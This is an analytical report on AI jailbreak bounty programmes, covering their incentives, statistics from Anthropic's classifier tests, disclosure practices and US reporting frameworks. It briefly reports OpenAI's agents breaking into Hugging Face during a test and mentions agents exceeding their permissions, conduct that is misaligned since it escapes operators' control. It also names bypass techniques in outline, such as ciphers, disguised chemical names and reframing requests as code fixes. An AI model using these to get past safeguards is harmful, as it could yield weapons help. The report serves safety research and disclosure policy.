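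OpenAI's safety bounty pays for some prompt injections. The attack must make another person's AI agent do something harmful or leak private data, and it must work at least half the time. A company can therefore reward attacks whose results vary by chance, as long as it sets a success rate in advance.

### What a participant can expect to earn

A researcher deciding whether to take part can estimate the average pay for the work:

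expected hourly pay = prize × chance of winning ÷ hours of work

Suppose the prize is $50,000 and the work takes 40 hours. A newcomer with a 2% chance of winning would earn an average of $25 an hour, while an expert with a 50% chance would average $625. A specialist who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would need at least an 8% chance of winning for the attempt to pay as well. At OpenAI's earlier prize of $25,000, the specialist would have needed at least a 16% chance.

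These are averages, and most people with an 8% chance would earn nothing. Someone who depends on the income may reasonably prefer a lower but certain wage. The formula also assumes that a winner gets the full amount, but a developer that grades answers on a sliding scale may pay less.

Competition reduces the expected pay further if only the first winner gets the prize. In this invented example, the prize is $25,000, and each participant has an independent 5% chance of finding a winning prompt in 40 hours. Everyone who finds one is equally likely to be first:

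| Number of participants | Chance that anybody wins | Each participant's chance of the prize | Expected hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 3.2% | $20 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.0% | $6 |

The larger contest is better for the developer, which is almost certain to learn of a jailbreak and still pays only $25,000. It is much worse for the participants, who together do five times as much work for the same prize.

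Anthropic's standing programme pays for each novel jailbreak, so a participant's expected earnings depend less on whether others succeed. With the same 5% chance, a participant could expect about $44 an hour if a jailbreak earned the full $35,000, or somewhat less after allowing for duplicates. If 100 people took part, Anthropic could expect to pay up to $175,000 for about five jailbreaks.

Researchers may also take part to build a reputation, but confidentiality reduces that benefit. Anthropic lets participants say they were in the programme, although they need permission to describe what they found. AI Frontiers cites an earlier warning from Anthropic that dishonest researchers might sell jailbreaks on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

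### One large prize or many payments

A single large prize makes people concentrate on the most dangerous jailbreaks, and it leaves the developer with few reports to grade. But it also gives participants a reason to keep a partial jailbreak to themselves while they try to complete it. Once somebody has won, the others have little reason to continue, so the developer may learn of only one jailbreak even if many exist.

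Paying for every finding keeps people searching and gives the developer more examples for training its classifiers, but the number of findings can make it expensive. Paying even $10 for each of the 157,308 successes in Gray Swan's November competition would have cost almost $1.6 million, much of it presumably for slight variations on the same attacks, and would have encouraged people to submit more variations.

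Scoring software like 0DIN's can reduce the work of sorting reports. It is less suited to judging whether a detailed biology answer is correct, so a programme that bases payments on accuracy still needs experts.

A jailbreak programme could copy some features of OpenAI's bounty for software flaws. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports, gives larger bonuses to researchers in higher tiers of its loyalty programme and sets aside extra money for tests of new features. A jailbreak programme could similarly pay modest sums for well-explained partial successes and keep its largest reward for universal jailbreaks. This would probably produce more useful reports than rewarding only the first complete success, because people who gave up early would still have a reason to report what they had found.

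### Closed or open entry

Participants in a biology bounty programme see dangerous questions and, if they succeed, detailed and perhaps accurate answers. A public contest with the same rules would give this material to strangers and might attract people who want to misuse it. Vetting and confidentiality agreements reduce that risk. They also save time for the biology experts who grade submissions, since fewer people can send in weak ones.

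Real attackers do not need a developer's approval, and some have skills that an application form would miss. A self-taught hobbyist with no affiliation may be better at jailbreaking than a widely published biologist. Suppose a company can admit either 50 vetted experts who each have a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak, or 500 members of the public who each have a 1% chance. It can expect five successes from either group. The experts are much easier to manage, but the larger group may find a wider range of techniques. If the vetting does not select the most skilled people, the company can expect fewer jailbreaks from the small group.

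Confidentiality terms may also keep capable researchers away. AI Frontiers describes mostly critical reactions on Hacker News to the GPT-5.5 contest, including one from a reader who was interested in the work but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum comments cannot show how many stayed out for this reason.

Anthropic restricts entry to its biology programme but lets anyone enter its cybersecurity programme. AI Frontiers attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risks. It says that after the government's order in June, Anthropic needed to show that it could handle reports. The timing supports this explanation, but cyber jailbreaks are also easier to test safely than biological ones and do less lasting damage if they leak. Few people are likely to spend 40 hours on a difficult attack for an unpaid programme, even if anyone can enter.

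A developer could let anyone enter a biology programme without approval and still keep its dangerous questions and the model's answers secret. A universal jailbreak should work on any question in its subject, so entrants could submit prompts without seeing the questions, and the developer could test them privately. It could try each prompt on a few questions first to discard weak entries, then check a winner's identity before paying. Entrants would still need to develop their attacks on a public model and might lose their accounts for doing so, unless the rules protected them. They would also find it harder to improve a prompt if they learned only its score.

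## What bounty programmes have found

Most of the detailed public results on jailbreak bounties come from Anthropic. Participants found no universal jailbreak in its first closed programme, one in a week-long public challenge, and five in later tests of four versions of its classifiers. These counts are hard to compare because the safeguards, the rules and the amount of effort differed between tests.

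### The first closed programme

Sharma and colleagues describe a two-month test of their prototype, the version that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405 of them. The team counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and triggered at least three blocks. Participants had to find one technique that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the safeguards worked and, for most of the programme, let them revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

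An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the average answer from a model without safety training. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered, and spent $95,000 in total.

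The team estimates that participants worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It based this on usage logs and participants' own reports of their hours, which may have made the estimate too high. The payments average about $20 per hour.

Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than weaknesses in the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points through their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were graded as much more useful than they were. But participants may also have missed stronger attacks, because the rules gave them no financial reason to look for more detail once they had reached half of it.

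The choice of questions also affected the results. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included an answer to the hardest. In a contest that requires all ten answers, one unusually hard question can determine whether anyone wins.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, arguing that a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The detailed results support him. Jailbreaks in nine reports got past the safeguards on most of the questions, so "no universal jailbreak" would be a poor summary of the test. Anthropic did, however, pay for partial successes and publish how far they got.

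### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a demonstration model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It offered no money at first. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's technique borderline because he had to feed the model parts of the last answer and change the prompt substantially for some other questions. The remaining two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total,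 $25,000 more than it had advertised.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its results chart shows that 339 people passed the first question, so the participant count may leave out everyone who failed it.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who kept triggering them and retrain them once it knew of a weakness.

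The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic regraded the work of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth, and the number of winners stayed at four.

### Four versions of the classifiers

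Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four successive designs, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They recorded a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and a universal jailbreak when one did so for all eight. They do not report the number of participants or the total paid.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
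|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but one high-risk vulnerability is too few to show that it is stronger than the previous system. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7, and testers would find one or none almost half the time by chance. There is better evidence that the newer designs improved on the 2025 design. Together they had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the 2025 design's rate.

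Anthropic also changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions, and added 5% for each especially detailed answer. Participants therefore had less reason to report a technique that worked on six questions, which could have lowered the count of high-risk vulnerabilities even if the safeguards had stayed the same. Anthropic also made the work easier by giving participants old questions and their grading criteria to practise on, and it replaced four of the eight test questions.

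The number of attempts, and therefore every rate in the table, depends on a judgement about whom to count. The team counted only people who had more than 5% of their requests refused, because others might have been using the free access for something else.

### Hours per universal jailbreak

Dividing the total hours of work by the number of universal jailbreaks gives a rough price in effort. Cunningham and colleagues report total hours only for their final system, on which people made about 114 attempts an hour. The estimates for the other three systems below assume the same pace:

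| Test | Total hours | Universal jailbreaks | Hours per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First closed programme | 4,720 | 0 | None found |
| Public challenge | 3,700 | 1 | 3,700 |
| 2025 design, rebuilt | About 6,100 | 4 | About 1,500 |
| One classifier for question and answer | About 2,000 | 1 | About 2,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | About 5,000 | 0 | None found |
| Probe, then classifier | 1,736 | 0 | None found |

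The public challenge's figure of 3,700 hours per accepted jailbreak would be 1,850 if Anthropic had also accepted the borderline jailbreak, and 925 if it had counted everyone who got all eight answers.

Successful participants reported far fewer hours than the estimated 1,500, which also includes the work of everyone who failed. Those who found the four universal jailbreaks in the rebuilt 2025 design said they had spent an average of 27 hours on each. A developer needs the 1,500-hour estimate to decide how large a programme to run, but the 27-hour average is more relevant to a skilled attacker.

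These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the safeguards. The prototype achieved its clean result while blocking nearly half of all harmless traffic, which would make it unusable as a commercial product. The public challenge gave instant feedback, while participants in the first programme usually got one chance to revise. The programmes also had different questions and participants. Someone who had spent months attacking one version of the classifiers could start on the next with techniques that partly worked.

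Success rates depend heavily on how a programme defines success. Participants in Gray Swan's public competition succeeded about once in every 36 messages, while attackers of Anthropic's final system found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, a rate more than 5,000 times lower. In Gray Swan's competition, one harmful answer from any of several models could count, whereas Anthropic wanted one technique that worked on most of its questions in its best-defended subject.

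### Programmes with little public data

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran another external bounty. SecurityWeek reports that it lasted over 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak.

The unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 opened in July. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two months later, it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the cyber safeguards on Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. It did not say how many people took part, how many reports they sent or how many of those were valid. The statement also does not rule out jailbreaks one level below critical, which could still be serious.

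OpenAI's three biology contests are harder to assess. AI Frontiers, which reviewed these programmes in August 2026, names no winner and gives no number of entrants. The NDA barred any winner from announcing the finding without OpenAI's consent, so participants' silence is not evidence that the prizes went unclaimed.

0DIN receives hundreds of reports a month, far more than any of these contests, but its bounty covers many models and many kinds of harm. Thal describes six published techniques from the programme, each of which worked on several leading models when a researcher found it. The monthly total and the six examples don't show how many hours people spent or how many reports concerned universal jailbreaks.

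### What an unclaimed prize means

A valid jailbreak report proves that a weakness exists. A contest without a winner is much weaker evidence, because chance alone can explain many of the clean results. If successes come at a steady average rate, the probability of seeing none is:

chance of no success = e^(−expected number of successes)

The rebuilt 2025 design had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, and the final system had none in 198,000. If the final system were no better than the rebuilt design, that many attempts would produce about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and there would be a 32% chance of finding none.

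The Fable 5 bounty is even less informative on its own. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, and at that rate 1,000 hours of testing would find none about 76% of the time. That rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single success, but 1,000 hours would be a short test even if the rate were off by a factor of two.

The system with a small classifier followed by a large one had the most convincing clean result. At the old rate of discovery, 569,000 attempts would have had only a 4% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. Yet Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The safeguards had probably improved, since hundreds of thousands of attempts by bounty participants had failed, but the bounty had not attracted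 or equipped the people who could break them.

Low pay may be one reason. In the public challenge, all four winners finished after Anthropic announced the prizes. The money may have drawn in better attackers or persuaded people to keep going, but the winners may have needed six days regardless of the prizes. The data are consistent with all of these explanations. OpenAI doubled its biology prize in July 2026, but this will not isolate the effect of higher pay either, because the permanent programme that offers the larger prize also covers newer models than the contest before it.

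There are also fewer capable participants than the number of invitations suggests. Fewer than half of the people Anthropic invited to its first programme became active, so a company that reports only how many people it admitted will exaggerate how much effort went into the testing.

A bounty with strict rules can go unclaimed even when serious problems remain. The two best-known claimed bypasses of Fable 5, by Pliny the Liberator and by Amazon researchers, both came from outside the bounty. Anthropic did not accept either as a universal jailbreak, so a programme that looked only for universal jailbreaks could have worked as intended and still given no warning of the model's suspension.

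A company could make an unclaimed prize more informative by publishing the number of active participants, the hours they spent, the best partial result and the rules for success. It could also include an older system with a known universal jailbreak in the same contest. If participants broke only the older system, low pay and lack of skill would be less plausible explanations for their failure to break the new one.

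### Whether repairs lasted

The clearest link between jailbreak findings and a specific fix is Anthropic's replacement of separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. Participants in the public challenge had used ciphers to beat the output classifier and had replaced chemical names with harmless words. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same kind of disguise among the weaknesses that led to the redesign. They do not say which weaknesses they learned about from bounty participants and which from other testing.

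The new classifier made this class of attack harder but did not eliminate it. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by about half, and participants found one universal jailbreak instead of four, although they also made only a third as many attempts. The person who found that jailbreak reported spending 100 hours on it, nearly four times the average for the old design.

The classifier that Anthropic trained against the Amazon technique is a more specific fix, with a reported success rate of over 99%, but it followed a private report rather than a bounty report. Anthropic has not published a comparable success rate for a fix that followed a named bounty report.

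0DIN tries its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model release. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 test ended early because the model was suspended, so 11 is a minimum.

Known techniques clearly became much less effective between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, even if the final count would have been several times higher. The drop from 130 to 91 shows how slowly this can happen from one model to the next. Most of the jailbreaks that worked on the older model apparently still worked on the newer one, unless 0DIN had added many new ones to its catalogue in between. Hall does not say how serious the surviving jailbreaks were, and a developer may reasonably put off fixing one that reproduces a song lyric. 0DIN sells a tool for running such tests, so it benefits when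 customers worry about old jailbreaks.

### Where the comparison with software bounties fails

In an ordinary software bounty, engineers remove a flaw permanently when they repair it. If a program has 20 flaws that are equally hard to find, and the company has repaired 15, the same group of researchers will need about four times as long to find the next one as they needed for the first. That slowdown is a sign of progress, but a slowdown can also mean that the researchers have moved on to a newer programme with easier targets, so a company has to check that they are still trying.

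Blocking reported jailbreaks one at a time is unlikely to exhaust them. In FAR.AI's random sample, 18 of 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that share held across the full pool of more than 100 million combinations, there would be about 1.8 million, so blocking one reported prompt would barely change the next researcher's chances. Retraining on that prompt might stop thousands of related ones or only close copies, and it isn't possible to tell which from the number of reports received.

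The variants are also easy to produce. Thal writes that attackers apply the same technique to drugs one day and biological weapons the next. The value of a bounty therefore depends on how much the developer generalises from each report.

Adding participants is worthwhile only if they bring different methods. The overlap between their findings can help measure this. Suppose two groups search the same program independently, each finds ten flaws, and five appear on both lists. The first group also found half of the second group's flaws, which suggests that it found about half of all the flaws and that there are about 20 in total. This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. When some are much harder to find than others, both groups tend to find the easy ones, and the true total is higher.

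The same calculation could work for jailbreaks if developers sorted them by the fix that stops them. Two prompts would count as one finding if training the classifier on either one blocked both. Little overlap between the two groups' findings would then suggest that many weaknesses remain, even if each group had found only a few. The developer would need to keep the groups from sharing techniques and leave the safeguards unchanged until both had finished.

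## How findings are reported, shared and acted on

A jailbreak report is useful only if it reaches somebody who can fix the safeguards. For ordinary software flaws, the security industry uses coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the software's maker privately, waits up to a few months for a fix and then publishes. When a flaw affects several companies, CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, can take the report, arrange the fixes and then publish an advisory, as it has done since 1988. No single company can use this process to suppress a finding indefinitely.

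AI developers have no equivalent routine for jailbreaks. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, describe the consequences in an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers. Both would benefit from better reporting channels, and much of their evidence comes from their own experience, but anyone can check their claims about the companies' published rules.

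### Reports without a reply

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI through its email address for safety problems. He attached screenshots of the model's answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form that reports it as unlawful. Google does not acknowledge the thumbs-down, and it states on the form that a report does not guarantee any action. These tools may be adequate for reporting a single bad answer, but they are unsuitable for a universal jailbreak because they have no place to describe the technique, and blocking one answer leaves the technique working.

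OpenAI and Anthropic have better reporting channels, but for biological jailbreaks these channels are their bounty programmes, which accept reports only from approved researchers. Gleave and Barton-Cooper have had to contact staff they knew personally to get attention for their findings. Even then, according to Gleave, developers decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

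A company may fix a jailbreak without replying to the researcher who reported it. Without a reply, the researcher cannot tell whether it is safe to publish or whether to send the report again.

The AI Frontiers article suggests that companies may also have a legal reason to stay silent. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help somebody sue it for negligence. OpenAI has shown that it cares about liability. In April 2026, it testified in support of a bill to limit liability for mass harm traced to advanced AI, though it later retreated. There is no direct evidence that fear of liability explains any unanswered report. Ignoring a report could also hurt a developer in court, because the researcher would still have the email as evidence that it was sent.

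### Reproducing a jailbreak

A developer that receives a report first has to check whether the jailbreak works. This is harder than for most software flaws because results vary by chance. If a jailbreak works on 30% of attempts, a developer that tries it five times has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing only failures and may wrongly reject the report.

A good report gives the prompt, the number of attempts and the number of successes. It also needs the exact model version, the settings and the product in which the researcher used the prompt, since a company may run different classifiers in its chat service and its programming tool. A common format would save work for researchers who report to several companies and help each company compare new reports with earlier ones.

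In July 2026, researchers from six US universities, including MIT, Stanford and Princeton, released an open-source tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. A researcher could use it to reach several companies through an organisation they already know. The project is at an early stage and depends on AI developers choosing to respond.

### Safe harbour for testers

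People who look for jailbreaks have to ask a model for things its usage policy forbids, so they risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. AI Frontiers warns that such promises may not clearly protect jailbreak testers, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their standard security channels.

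Developers have reason to be careful about widening a safe harbour, because a criminal whose account triggers the classifiers could claim to be a researcher. A developer could reduce this problem by requiring testers to register an account beforehand, stop once they have shown that a technique works, and report it within a few days. It could then continue to ban people who had not registered.

However, one company's promise does not bind another, so a researcher who wants to test a technique on five companies' models needs protection from all five. Without it, the safest course is to test only one model, and the other four companies may never learn that their models have the same weakness.

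### When a finding can be published

The NDA for OpenAI's biology programme covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. According to AI Frontiers, neither this agreement nor Anthropic's clearly lets a participant warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

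Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no NDA and explicitly lets participants report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic rejects these terms for biological jailbreaks.

The AI Frontiers article proposes a compromise in which full prompts and harmful answers would stay secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also tell governments and other affected companies without waiting for permission.

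The main difficulty is that a general description can be enough to recreate a jailbreak. For example, much of the technique in the Amazon case in June was to ask the model to fix code instead of reviewing it. A fixed deadline is also riskier for jailbreaks than for software flaws, because a repair may stop only some versions of the technique. A deadline would work better if the developer could ask an independent reviewer for an extension when it can show that a dangerous version still works.

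Permanent secrecy has drawbacks too. It can hide a developer's poor safeguards or slow repairs from customers and governments, and some researchers may respond by publishing without warning the company. AI Frontiers cites an independent researcher's public disclosure of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as an example of what can happen when companies threaten researchers or break commitments to them.

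Publishing statistics would address part of this problem without helping attackers. A developer could report how many jailbreaks it confirmed, how severe they were and how long each repair took. The figures would need context, because a company that welcomes reports will receive more of them than a company that ignores them. Comparing repair times for jailbreaks of similar severity would be fairer than comparing the number of reports.

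### Techniques that work on several companies' models

Attackers can switch between companies' models, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* notes, so a fix by one company achieves little if the same jailbreak still works elsewhere.

Suppose a technique works on five companies' models, and each company has an independent 20% chance of discovering it in a given month. The chance that all five discover it that month is about 0.03% (0.2⁵), but the chance that at least one does is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If the first company to discover it immediately tells the other four, the chance that all five know about it by the end of the month rises to about 67%.

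Sharing also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation that receives a working jailbreak has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with six recipients and 45% with 120. It is probably best to share different amounts of detail with different recipients. Companies whose models are vulnerable need the prompt, but others may need only a description of the weakness or a detection rule.

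### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main arrangement for sharing jailbreaks is the voluntary agreement that all the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks
- threats, such as groups trying to gain access to a model or tamper with it
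- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

The agreement focuses on national security and public safety, so a jailbreak that only helps with petty fraud probably falls outside it. Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. For example, Google could use a jailbreak that Anthropic shared to train a classifier or test a new model, but not to improve its products more generally. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which can restrict what rivals tell one another.

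Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and to develop guidance and test data for dual-use biology and cybersecurity prompts. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) adds that the shared information has led to concrete safety improvements. Neither publication reports how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them or how many led to a fix.

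It is also unclear what members must share. An online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The Forum says the agreement enables companies to share, which suggests that a member can keep an embarrassing jailbreak to itself.

SpaceXAI is not a member, and its Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards of the four models that FAR.AI tested. The Forum intends to try sharing with other leading AI companies, but those with the weakest safeguards may have the least interest in joining. Membership does not guarantee good safeguards either. Google had been part of the agreement for 16 months when FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

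Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes plans for another exchange from a much larger group. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 member organisations, published the plans in August 2026. Members would report security incidents and near misses confidentially, notify affected organisations and turn the lessons into guidance for everyone. Nvidia's main concern is AI agents that exceed their permissions, but the draft also covers failures of safeguards. It applies to both open and closed models, and no single company would control the findings.

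Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse dedicated to jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year from vetted researchers, grade them on a common scale and tell every affected company and relevant government body at the same time. Participating companies would pay for the bounties. Researchers would no longer have to depend on the company whose safeguards had failed. However, the clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need very good security.

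### How fast Anthropic has promised to act

When the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced how it would handle future jailbreaks:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A report arrives through a key channel | A team monitors these channels around the clock | None for a reply |
| Anthropic confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class | It begins deploying preliminary protections | Starts immediately, with no date for a full fix |
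| Anthropic identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse | It investigates and notifies the government | "Quickly" |
| Anthropic builds a new safeguard in response | It gives the government access for independent tests | None |
| Anthropic prepares a report on threats | It gives the government the report before publication | Before publication |

These promises are more specific than a general duty to cooperate, but they leave Anthropic considerable discretion. Anthropic promises immediate protection only after it has confirmed a jailbreak's severity, and it sets no deadline for doing so. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A jailbreak that could do the same damage but that nobody has used yet might not qualify.

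The Amazon bypass shows why preliminary protections matter. Anthropic trained a new classifier within 18 days of the government's order, but Fable 5 was offline the whole time. If the model had stayed online, attackers could have used the technique for much of that period. A developer could block a whole class of related requests while it trains a more precise classifier. That would annoy legitimate users, but much less than withdrawing the model.

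Anthropic has not named the government body that would receive its notices. An obvious candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But the centre is in a weak position. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

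### Gold Eagle and software flaws

Anthropic also promised to take part in Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software, many of which AI models can now find. President Trump called for the clearinghouse in an executive order of 2 June 2026, and the White House launched it on 14 July. It is separate from the body that Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose, and was not set up to collect jailbreaks.

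*White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that companies and agencies will use the clearinghouse to avoid duplicating work, check that reported vulnerabilities are real and decide which to fix first. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it together.

A single jailbreak could still require action from both Gold Eagle and an AI developer. Suppose a researcher jailbreaks a model, which then finds an unknown flaw in software that banks use. Gold Eagle could help the banks patch the flaw, but the AI developer would still have to fix the jailbreak, or someone else could use it to find a different flaw.

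Participation is voluntary, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that companies have no duty to report anything to it. Legal protections for companies that share such information were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. Without these protections, a company's lawyers might advise it to share less. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk. Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well.

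At the launch, the administration did not specify which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The lack of detail on data protection is serious because a list of unpatched flaws in essential services would be very valuable to an attacker. Experts consulted for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

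### The unpublished federal testing framework

The June order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing powerful models before release. A developer can submit a model, and the government uses a classified benchmark to decide whether its cyber capabilities are advanced enough for special treatment. If they are, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

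The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was unpublished as of 10 September. The public therefore cannot tell whether the framework includes a severity scale for jailbreaks. Leaked details suggest that its thresholds are vague. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it does not clearly define a national security risk. The benchmark described in the order also measures a model's capabilities, not its safeguards, though Anthropic has promised to let the government test both.

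Detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers assess and improve their own systems, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This is a good reason to classify the test questions, but not the procedure for deciding which models the government reviews or how it responds to a dangerous finding. Small developers cannot prepare if they have not seen the rules. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, while Fortune (2026) reports that much of the rest of the industry did not know which models it covered.

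The framework also excludes open models, for which testing before release would be especially useful because developers cannot add classifiers afterwards.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Yet the framework includes no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by models they have not yet released, according to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

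Federal agencies later issued separate guidance on incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, which include shutting down unwanted behaviour, confirming that it has stopped before agents resume work, and notifying the government. The guidance covers agents that break their operators' rules without being told to, whereas in a jailbreak a person deliberately causes the unwanted behaviour. A developer could still use much of the same procedure to respond to a jailbreak.

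### Which jailbreaks count as incidents

Mandatory reporting would reach companies that stay out of voluntary schemes, but a law has to define what they must report. The Frontier Model Forum separates incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specified event, from the routine exchange of information about weaknesses. It recommends defining reportable incidents narrowly and sharing information about near misses voluntarily.

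Under a definition that requires actual harm, a company could learn of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and have no duty to report it, because nobody had used it yet. If the definition included every successful jailbreak, an agency could easily overlook the few dangerous ones among many trivial reports. A severity scale could help, for example if companies had to report only jailbreaks rated high or critical. The agency would then need to check some of the lower ratings, since a company could avoid reporting a jailbreak by giving it a low score.

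The Forum also warns that companies will share less with one another if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. This concern is reasonable, although the Forum's members would have to comply with any new reporting law and so have an interest in keeping it narrow. A law could base the duty on how dangerous a jailbreak is, whether or not the company has shared it, so that companies would gain no legal advantage by keeping quiet.

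Deadlines involve a similar compromise. The Forum argues that a company cannot reliably analyse causes within a very short time. But it could send a brief notice within a day or two, naming the model and the type of harm, and a full report some weeks later.

The European Union and California have both set expectations for AI developers that go beyond voluntary federal guidance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, refers to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to California's Senate Bill 53. The effect of any such rules on jailbreaks depends on whether companies must report a serious weakness when a researcher finds it, or only after someone has used it to cause harm.
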